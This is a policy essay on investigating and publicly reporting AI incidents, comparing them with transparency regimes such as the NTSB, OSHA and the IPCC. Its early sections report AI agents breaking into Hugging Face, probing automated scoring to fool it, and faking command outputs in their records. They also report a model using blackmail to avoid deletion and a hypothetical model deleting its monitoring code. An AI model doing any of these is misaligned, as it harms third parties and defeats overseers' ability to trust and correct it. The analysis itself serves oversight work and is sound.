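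The finished report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This was very fast for a complex incident in July, compared with 17 months for the Alaska Airlines panel. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes five weeks after the Washington collision, long before it had finished investigating. AI investigators could also issue urgent recommendations before they finish an investigation.

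Other developers can learn from what Wijk and colleagues found. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their test, as early accounts had suggested. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which may be true of about 30–40% of the tasks in that test. The agents that attacked Epoch AI's website also had an impossible task. A permanent board could have connected the two cases and recommended that everyone who tests agents check whether the tasks can be done.

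Future investigators can also learn from the problems the team had with the records. The records didn't give the time of each action, so the team had to reconstruct it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. An agent's records therefore have to be protected from the agent, as well as being able to survive an accident as aircraft recorders do.

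There was too much material to read by hand, so the team used around $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them, although they saw no sign of this. An investigation board would want to use a model from a different developer, or at least one that wasn't involved in the attack.

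### GovAI's proposals

GovAI argues that such investigations shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Its policy brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, credits the voluntary investigations with concrete lessons but points out that their limited scope left important questions open. The EU's rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers. The brief recommends that governments:

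- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry

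Tracing agents matters because the victim may not know whom to ask. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI and the outside researchers still disagree about what the agents did.

The Alaska Airlines accident shows why governments should settle data preservation in advance. The plane's cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it. The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018. AI incident records have a similar gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. This is the reasoning an agent writes as it works, and it can help to show why the agent acted. Investigators can't recover it if the developer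 has deleted it. Keeping everything would be expensive and would worry users whose conversations are in the logs, so a sensible rule might require developers to keep records of all agent activity for a short time, and for a long time once someone reports an incident.

The last proposal is closest to how the NTSB handles replies, but it is stricter, since developers would have to plan their fixes and someone would check on them. Lessons for the rest of the industry could stay voluntary and still be tracked publicly. If a board recommended testing for impossible tasks, it could ask ten developers whether they do so and publish the answers. This would be harder with hospitals and other users of AI, because there are too many to ask individually.

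The hardest practical problem the brief leaves open is who should investigate. An internal review can have some value, as when Australia's government found fault with its own handling of the Medicare breach, but the government initially withheld that review. Private groups such as METR have the skills and can work quickly, but they need the developer's permission. A public board with subpoena power and a small permanent staff could bring in such groups for particular cases, which would resemble the NTSB's arrangement.

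### Whether an AI failure can be repeated

A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may have changed or withdrawn it by the time anyone investigates. If investigators can't reproduce the behaviour behind an incident, they might only be able to guess at its cause.

The right remedy for an incident depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get round the filter. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations.

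Randomness is a limited obstacle to investigating a model because investigators can run it many times and change one factor at a time. Air crash investigators can't repeat a crash this way. In one experiment that the essay describes, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. This is good evidence that the instruction made blackmail more likely.

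Rare behaviour is harder to study. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that happens once in 100 runs, and about 30,000 for one that happens once in 10,000. Doing 30,000 runs is practical for short conversations, but much less so for agents that work for days, as some at OpenAI did.

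Recreating the circumstances is a more serious problem. The essay calls it "far from given" that investigators can replicate an incident. At a minimum, they need the full message history and copies of the files the model was working with. Replication may still fail if the model used a live website that has since changed, because a simulation of the website might not produce the same behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also influenced one another through tens of thousands of messages. Investigators could restart a single agent from a saved point, with the messages it had read, but replaying the whole incident would be close to impossible.

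They would also need access to the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the outside team couldn't query, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Because this obstacle comes from how a company stores its models, a rule requiring companies to preserve models as well as logs could remove it.

Investigators often don't need a rerun, because the most useful causes to identify may have little to do with the model. The NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's training and oversight, which it could establish from documents and interviews. Wijk and colleagues could likewise establish that agents had received impossible tasks by accident. Other developers can check their own tests for the same mistake even if nobody finds out why the model responded as it did.

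## Publishing company names to create pressure for safety

Readers use a priority list or an investigation report mainly to learn what to fix. A report that names a company can also create pressure. Customers, investors, neighbours and journalists react to the named company, the company improves to satisfy them, and other companies improve to avoid being named next. This pressure probably contributed to Microsoft's response to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

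### Targeted transparency

In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) study "targeted transparency" policies, in which a government makes companies publish particular facts in a standard format to reduce a particular risk. Calorie counts on American menus are an example. The term excludes freedom of information laws, which open records without aiming at one outcome.

The theory describes a cycle in which people notice the information, understand it and use it in a choice. The company then notices that their choices have changed, works out why, and responds by reducing the risk. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a diner may order the same meal because they never saw the calorie count, or a restaurant may blame the price when it sells fewer burgers.

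Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) argue in *Transparency Policies* that the most important condition is that new information "becomes embedded in the decision routines of information users". A safety rating on a new car can become part of buyers' decisions because they see it while comparing cars. If a city published the places where jaywalkers get hurt, lifelong jaywalkers would probably ignore the information.

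Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that cut their pollution before the public and press had responded to the figures. When companies act this early, the theory is harder to test, because a lack of public response could mean that the policy failed or that it had already worked.

### Toxic chemicals and share prices

American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory in the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of these releases are legal. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), the first totals were a shock. Congressman Henry Waxman had estimated in 1985 that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and industry called the figure paranoid, but companies then reported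 2.7 billion pounds.

Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that journalists wrote more about the firms with the highest figures, and that the average firm lost $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures first came out in June 1989. Resources' *The Green and the Gold* puts the typical loss at 0.2–0.3% of a company's value. Konar and Cohen (1997) showed in *Information as Regulation* that the firms whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by 46% from 1988 to 1999.

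There are problems with the evidence for each step, although together it appears to support the theory. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that the share price studies treated hundreds of firms as separate pieces of evidence, although every firm's figures came out on the same day and other news that day could have moved many of their share prices together. When she corrected for this among oil companies, the effect was no longer significant. She also found that refineries cut toxic releases partly as a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Cohen (2001) himself cautioned in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that share price falls after bad environmental news may reflect only the fines and clean-up costs that investors expect.

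Evidence on ownership also casts doubt on the share price explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied what happened when the agency added hundreds of chemicals to the list, and found that privately owned firms, which have no share price to protect, improved faster than others.

Some of the reductions happened only on paper. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 to changes in how companies counted. For example, a factory might report an activity as recycling one year and as part of its production process the next, when it no longer had to report it. (Some changes went the other way. New estimating methods raised paper mills' reported methanol emissions, in some cases tenfold.)

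Another problem was that the inventory counted pounds regardless of how harmful the chemical was, so executives who wanted to get off the list of top polluters looked for quick cuts in weight. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. The national figures are somewhat better, since releases of suspected carcinogens fell by 16% from 1995 to 1999, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals.

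### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that naming one company changes how others behave comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce these cutoffs.

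*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used the cutoffs as a natural experiment. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved about as badly as one fined $39,000, but is much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. The study compared other workplaces near companies just above and just below the cutoffs. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and also had fewer serious accidents. For comparison, an earlier study found that inspecting a workplace reduces its own later violations by 28–48%.

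In his published article, Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the method. Both figures are totals across many workplaces, and Johnson's 2022 slides show an effect up to 50 kilometres away.

The effect appeared only in areas with strong unions, including at non-union workplaces there. Johnson attributes this to workers using the publicity to demand safer conditions, and to employers acting first to avoid those demands. Managers might instead have improved safety because they expected more inspections, but then the strength of local unions shouldn't matter so much. Areas with strong unions could also differ in other ways.

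The press releases also had more effect where the local press was healthy. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a similar finding by the economist Pamela Campa, that firms pollute more where no local paper holds them to account.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The provision requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to include their safety citations. American companies must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator had been publishing the same information on its website since 2000, typically within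 24 hours of an inspection, so the effects of the provision can help show whether it matters where a finding is published.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected owners with other mines, before and after the change. It found that citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

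The explosion could have produced the same pattern by making the public angriest at the bigger, better-known owners. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to it alike, so anger alone probably doesn't explain the result.

A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average when it filed a notice of imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers calling these filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Fund managers read company filings as part of their job, but few would have searched the regulator's website, which listed citations mine by mine.

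### Restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Fung, Graham and Weil used restaurant grading as their model example of targeted transparency. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading.

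Later research has weakened the evidence for the 20% figure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California shortly before grading changed, so illness was already falling. Using the original method, they also found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion but accept that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California.

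Grades may still be useful. Ho and colleagues say that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so even a well-designed study could miss a substantial benefit. They also did not dispute the finding that diners respond to grades. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a warning message reduced it by a further 9%.

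The problem may be the grades themselves. Ho's earlier study of restaurant inspections, *Fudging the Nudge*, found that New York's inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable. If a restaurant's grade depends on who inspects it, diners may avoid little illness by following the grades.

### When naming works

In the two strongest cases, workplaces and mines, inspectors found the violations, so a company couldn't improve its record by not reporting them. Mines do report their own injuries, but the financial filings had to cover citations and deaths, so owners gained little by hiding a nonfatal injury. The information also reached people who could put pressure on the company and who would see it in their ordinary life or work. And the company could usually fix the problem itself, for example by installing a missing guardrail.

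A published safety measure has to match the harm closely enough that the easiest way for a company to improve its results is to be safer. Weil and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals may turn away high-risk patients when they have to publish their results. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating on healthier people, which leaves the sickest patients worse off.

### Why a company might tell less

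Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from people who could have stayed silent, often the developers themselves. Naming them makes silence more attractive. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. If it hides the incident and someone else exposes it, the cost is H, and the probability of exposure is p. A company that cared only about money would disclose when:

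D < p × H

If, for illustration, D were $20 million and H were $60 million, the company would disclose only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. That chance is close to one when an agent attacks an organisation that is sure to publicise the attack, and close to zero when nobody outside the company notices the harm. Publicity creates pressure by raising D, so the more it frightens other companies, the fewer incidents they will disclose voluntarily.

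A government can compensate by lowering D for companies that come forward, by fining those that conceal incidents, or by making exposure more likely, for example by protecting employees who speak up. None of this helps much if a company stops looking for incidents, since it can then truthfully tell a court that it didn't know. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents would address this more directly. Nobody seems to have measured how often the fear of lawsuits delays or prevents AI disclosures.

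Lawsuits can also encourage safety at other companies. Hoefer suggests that incident records would help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Anthropic has described how a broken practice form led its model to a live government site, so another developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a similar failure. That gives the developer's lawyers a reason to care about the report even if no customers read it.

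### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a legal promise that what a company or person reports in good faith will not be used against them, within set limits. GovAI recommends trying this out for early, candid reports of AI incidents. The details vary a great deal between existing American schemes:

| Scheme | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | A pilot or other individual from a penalty, if the report arrives within 10 days | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations |
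| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) voluntary disclosure | An airline from a fine, if it stops the violation at once and fixes the cause | Deliberate violations and those the FAA already knows about |
| Patient safety law of 2005 | A hospital's safety reports and analysis from use in most lawsuits | Medical records and other original facts |
| Cyber incident law of 2022 | The report itself from use as evidence in court | The same facts, if someone obtains them another way |

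The clearest evidence that such protection encourages reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 it made reporting by aviation staff confidential and free of punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Part of that increase may come from the new duty to report, and it doesn't show that flying became safer.

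Evidence from medicine is mixed. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. In a 2010 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so openness can't explain the whole drop, but it evidently didn't cause a surge in lawsuits. The hospitals did this without legal immunity. By contrast, many states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws did not generally reduce lawsuits, and made them more likely for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery.

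Critics say that safe harbours shield negligence, and their best example comes from aviation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure, which normally meant no fine, and the airline kept flying the planes for several more days. Some turned out to have cracks. The FAA did not propose a penalty, of $10.2 million, until a year later, after two of its inspectors had raised the alarm.

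As defenders can point out, the supervisor broke the programme's rules, which required Southwest to stop the violation immediately. But this means that how well a safe harbour works depends on the officials who run it. A second criticism is that injured people lose evidence they need. The cyber incident law deals with this fairly well by protecting the report but not the facts in it, so a victim can still obtain a company's logs and question its engineers.

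### Naming frontier AI companies

Fung and colleagues list six conditions under which transparency policies work best. Frontier AI meets only some of them:

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Missing information contributes to the risk | Partly, because buyers can't see what happens in a developer's tests |
| People agree on how to measure the problem | No, since there is no shared severity scale or published count of agent runs |
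| The message is simple enough to communicate | Yes for a break-in, less so for biased or misleading answers |
| Users are able and willing to choose differently | Large customers can, but outside victims are often not customers |
| Companies can improve | Yes for network limits and monitoring, less reliably for a model's behaviour |
| Uneven results are acceptable | Not for catastrophic risks |

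The last condition limits what publicity can do alone. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded petrol, which Congress banned rather than labelled because it would not accept some communities continuing to breathe more lead than others. Similarly, customers who avoid a careless AI developer don't protect third parties from its AI agents.

Investors could have more influence than they did a year ago. Anthropic filed to go public and disclosed the visa applications in the same month, October 2026. Securities law generally requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, which probably doesn't include 20 incomplete visa applications. The mining rule avoids this problem by requiring owners to list their serious citations however small the effect on profits. A similar rule could require listed AI developers to include every control incident in their quarterly reports.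 It would not cover private companies, and a 0.41% fall would be hard to notice among the daily swings of an AI stock, so the mining results may not carry over.

The workplace results might not carry over to AI either. The press releases Johnson studied reached employers who had given little thought to inspections, whereas a handful of AI developers already follow one another's failures closely. Pressure from employees is more likely to carry over. In the American Economic Association's interview *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson said that workers at companies such as Google were already using social media to publicise bad practices. Skilled AI researchers can also leave for a competitor, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions have elsewhere.

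Comparisons between developers will be unfair as long as disclosure is voluntary, just as raw crash counts are unfair to carmakers with good telemetry. A ranking that names companies should therefore be published only once every developer has to search for incidents in roughly the same way. It should also count incidents by severity, because otherwise companies will have the same reasons to reclassify incidents as the chemical firms had.

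So few companies develop frontier AI that removing names from a report gives little protection, so a safe harbour would have to limit by law how reports can be used. One modelled on the cyber incident law might have prevented California from using OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face breach as evidence in its case against the company, while still letting the state subpoena the company's security records and sue over poor security practices. This seems a reasonable balance, provided that a company loses the protection if it delays a report, fails to fix the fault or knew of the danger beforehand. The protection should also apply only to companies that come forward. If a victim or an outside researcher reveals the incident first, the government can name the developer without discouraging companies from reporting.

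## International and regional summary reports

Some reports combine evidence from many countries and companies into one assessment, usually without singling any of them out. They put less pressure on any one company than a named disclosure does, but readers can use them to see which problems recur. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and proposals for an international body on AI risks often call for "an IPCC for AI".

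### How the IPCC works

Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses unpaid authors from among them. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and addressed 78,007 comments from experts and governments.

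The authors give their findings a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Readers can therefore tell well-supported findings from educated guesses.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that each sentence still agrees with the full report. A government can't easily disown a text it has approved, but it can get material left out. In 2014, governments removed figures from the summary on cutting emissions that grouped countries by income, although the material stayed in the full report.

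### Who acted on the 2018 report

In December 2015, governments asked for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and they received it in October 2018. Its most quoted finding was that the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

Companies could turn this finding into a target. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that checks corporate climate plans, published a 1.5°C method six months later. In its simplest version, a company cuts its own emissions each year by at least 4.2% of their starting level, compared with 2.5% for the weaker goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In July 2022, the initiative stopped accepting new near-term targets based on the weaker goal. Thousands of companies have adopted its targets, so this is a clear case of an international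 summary shaping private decisions.

It is less clear how much pollution the targets prevented. The companies volunteered, and some would have cut emissions anyway. Many also met their targets partly by buying certificates for renewable electricity, which often don't increase how much is generated. Bjørn and colleagues estimated in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022 that, if this continued, 42% of the promised cuts in emissions from purchased energy would not be real. American chemical companies had similarly made some of their reductions only on paper.

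The climate campaigner Greta Thunberg submitted the report to the US Congress in September 2019 in place of prepared testimony. Newspapers and protesters turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had 12 years left, and Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, publicly objected that the report contained no such deadline. Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm (2020) found that people who had come across the report were more concerned about climate change, though concerned people were presumably also more likely to come across it.

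Critics call the IPCC slow and cautious. It finished its last two full assessments in 2014 and 2023 and expects to finish the next in 2029. Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". For example, the IPCC's 2007 projection of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise this century left out the possibility that ice flow would speed up, because the IPCC judged the science too uncertain to quantify the effect. But the same assessment wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and opponents used that one mistake for years to attack the whole assessment, which makes the IPCC's caution easier to understand.

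### Europe's count of telecom failures

European telecom reporting is a closer match for AI incident reporting because it starts with reports from companies. Operators must notify their national authority of significant failures. Each authority sends a yearly summary of the worst ones to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA removes the names of countries and operators and publishes totals. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports 188 incidents, the most since ENISA's records began in 2012.

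They also measured the damage by multiplying the number of users affected by the hours each incident lasted. An outage that cuts off 10,000 customers for three hours costs 30,000 user hours. The two measures suggest different priorities:

| Root cause in 2024 | Incidents | User hours lost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 |
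| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 |

An operator could use the more detailed figures to plan its spending. Cable cuts were the most common technical cause, with 41 incidents and 331 million lost user hours. Faulty software updates caused only 29 incidents but more than 500 million lost user hours, which is a good reason to test updates on a small part of the network first.

Trends are harder to interpret. Lost user hours fell from 3,906 million in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, and the hours lost to faulty updates fell by about 2,200 million, slightly more than the whole decline. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks are becoming more resilient, but a few very large failed updates in 2023 could also explain the decline. Outsiders can't check this because ENISA's public database doesn't show the operator or the country. They also can't tell how much failures caused by third parties increased.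 There were 65 in 2024, but the report gives both 52 and 38 for 2023, so the increase was either 25% or about 70%.

Telecom authorities rarely report near misses. ENISA's form has a category for them, but the authorities, who had agreed to concentrate on outages, used it only once in 2024. A similar category on an AI incident form seems likely to achieve little unless somebody asks for it to be filled in.

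Regulators, including ENISA itself, are the main users of the totals. After early editions of the summary, ENISA published advice in 2013 on surviving power cuts and in 2014 on protecting underground cables. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators took the advice. The summary is also slow to appear, and an outage in January 2024 was not included in the public totals until July 2025. A newer EU law, the NIS2 Directive, has replaced the separate telecom rules with reporting across many industries. This could make future summaries useful to more readers but harder to compare with the old ones.

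### Europe's report on risks from online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess each year the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. It also requires a yearly public report on the most prominent and recurrent of these risks across the EU, with best practices for reducing them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, adopted the second edition on 1 July, in cooperation with the European Commission. It covers the year to 16 February 2026.

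The Board drew on the published risk assessments of 25 services, independent audits, archives of online advertisements, records of moderation decisions, and submissions from researchers and civil society. Its report lists many risks, along with measures that companies say they take. The Board doesn't rank the risks in its examples by importance. For the second year running, it also doesn't identify any measure as a best practice, or even a good one, so a small platform that wants to protect teenagers can't learn from the report which measures to try first.

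Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, made much the same complaint about the first edition, saying that it gives a summary where the law asks for an assessment. Her comparison of the platforms' own reports suggests that an assessment would be difficult because the platforms rate the severity of risks differently. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta and TikTok five, while Google used no scale. The Board can't sensibly average these ratings, although regulators could press the companies to agree on a scale.

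Watolla also objects that the Board covered only risks that had already come true. She appears to have misread the passage she quotes, which says that the report does not present an overview of such cases. For anyone interested in incidents, the lack of that overview is the bigger gap. For instance, the report lists scams as a recurrent risk but doesn't give the number of victims.

Civil society groups have been the report's most visible users. Eurochild, a children's rights network, lists the recommendations it got into the first edition. In *Elections, health, scams* (2026), the fact-checking network EFCSN uses the second edition to demand action from platforms. This is partly circular, because that edition quotes the fact-checkers' own evidence in three chapters. But a regulator's endorsement can help a group that platforms would otherwise ignore.

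It is too early to tell whether platforms respond to the Board's reports. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how platforms' November 2025 risk assessments dealt with elections and civic debate, but the Board published its first report that same month, too late to influence them. The next round of assessments should be a fairer test.

Scott (2025) observed in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that, for the first edition, regulators still depended on companies to flag problems. Giving approved researchers access to platform data could reduce that dependence and improve the evidence in later editions. National regulators had received 77 applications for this access by July 2026, according to AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

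### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI is a series of reports that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.

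Bengio and colleagues conclude that real-world evidence for several risks is growing. Their evidence from after deployment comes from very different places:

| Risk | Main source of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images and fraud | Incident databases and some surveys | 2.2% of over 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made fake intimate images of them |
| Cyberattacks | AI developers' and security firms' reports on misuse | One developer found that attackers had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion |
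| Political influence | Developers' investigations of their own users | Little sign that people widely shared the AI-made material |
| Unreliable answers | Documented cases and studies of use | Lawyers cited court decisions that did not exist |

The survey is the most useful of these for judging how common a harm is, because it also counts people who weren't harmed. Developers' reports cover only what their monitors caught and what they decided to publish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on fake content comes from incident databases instead of systematic measurement, and that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether companies' safety practices work.

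The report used evidence published before December 2025 and appeared about two months later, which is quick by the IPCC's standards. Even so, parts of it were soon out of date. It stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack by itself, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. To keep up with developments, the team had published two short updates in autumn 2025, between the first and second editions. Further updates like these would probably help readers more than a longer annual volume.

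A hospital's security staff could learn from the report that AI agents are riskier than chatbots because people have fewer chances to intervene, but not which permissions to remove from their own agent. Like Britain's National Risk Register, the report is better suited to setting a budget than to planning immediate repairs.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United States voted against their appointment in early 2026, which matters because American companies hold many of the relevant records.

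The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence appeared on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree. The report covers the economy, the environment, human rights and culture as well as safety, and it warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027, so it is too soon to judge the panel's influence.

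At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His statement is fair for the published science but less true of incidents, because the panel assesses existing research and can't require a company to share its logs. The International AI Safety Report has the same limits.

### The OECD's monitor and its common form

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the fastest of these sources. It uses software to find news articles about AI harms, group those that describe the same event, and sort the events by type. A case can therefore appear soon after a newspaper covers it. But the monitor leaves out incidents that journalists don't cover, and its raw counts can't establish a trend.

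Other summaries share these problems. Bengio and colleagues include a chart of the monitor's data showing a steep rise since 2021 in reported incidents involving AI-generated content. They also rely on the AI Incident Database, which has the same weakness. Several international reports that agree deepfakes are spreading may be repeating the same newspaper stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

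In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The criteria cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the industry, and details of the data, model and task. If California and the EU both used the framework, an analyst could recognise when two reports described the same breach and count it once. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to fit with the framework, but no government appears to require reports to follow it.

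A shared form would also be of little use unless countries had reports to submit. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. ENISA can add up telecom failures because nearly every EU country reports some to it, but an international AI body would currently receive very few reports.

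### How the reports compare

The delays below run from an event, or from the last evidence used, to publication.

| Report | Delay | Main evidence | Who controls the text | Help in choosing what to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessments | Months to years | Published research | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | Good for setting emissions targets |
| ENISA's telecom summary | About 7 to 18 months | Compulsory reports from operators | An EU agency | Good on causes, little on remedies |
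| Digital Services Act report | About 4 to 16 months | Platforms' own assessments, audits and outside submissions | Regulators | Many options, unranked |
| International AI Safety Report | About 2 months at best | Research, databases and developers' reports | Independent writers | General priorities only |
| UN panel's report | Yearly from 2027 | Existing research | Independent experts | Too early to say |
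| OECD monitor | Often days after the news | News articles | The OECD, using automated sorting | Useful examples, uneven coverage |

The most independent writers have the least access to what happens inside companies. ENISA has the best incident data of the six, but it gets that data through regulators and can publish it only with the names removed. A summary report on AI incidents would probably involve the same trade-off, and anonymity would be harder to preserve because there are so few frontier developers.

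### How far the IPCC comparison holds

Climate scientists work mostly with public evidence, such as temperature records from weather stations and satellites, so several research groups can calculate warming separately and compare results. Evidence on AI incidents is mostly in private logs. Even an expert panel would have missed the Medicare breach until OpenAI chose to disclose it, if the panel had read only the published literature.

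AI also changes faster. A finding about carbon dioxide stays useful for decades, but a developer may withdraw an AI model before a panel finishes its chapter on it. This is less of a problem if the panel describes the circumstances of a failure rather than the model. Agents with unrestricted internet access and tests with impossible tasks caused trouble at more than one organisation in 2026, and both could cause it again with next year's models.

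Having governments approve summary reports line by line would probably do more harm than good. Approval gives them a stake in the result, which is valuable when the aim is a treaty. But a summary of AI incidents would often concern a few companies in the United States and China, and either government could object to an embarrassing sentence. A month of negotiation over the wording would not help a hospital that wants to know which safeguard failed.

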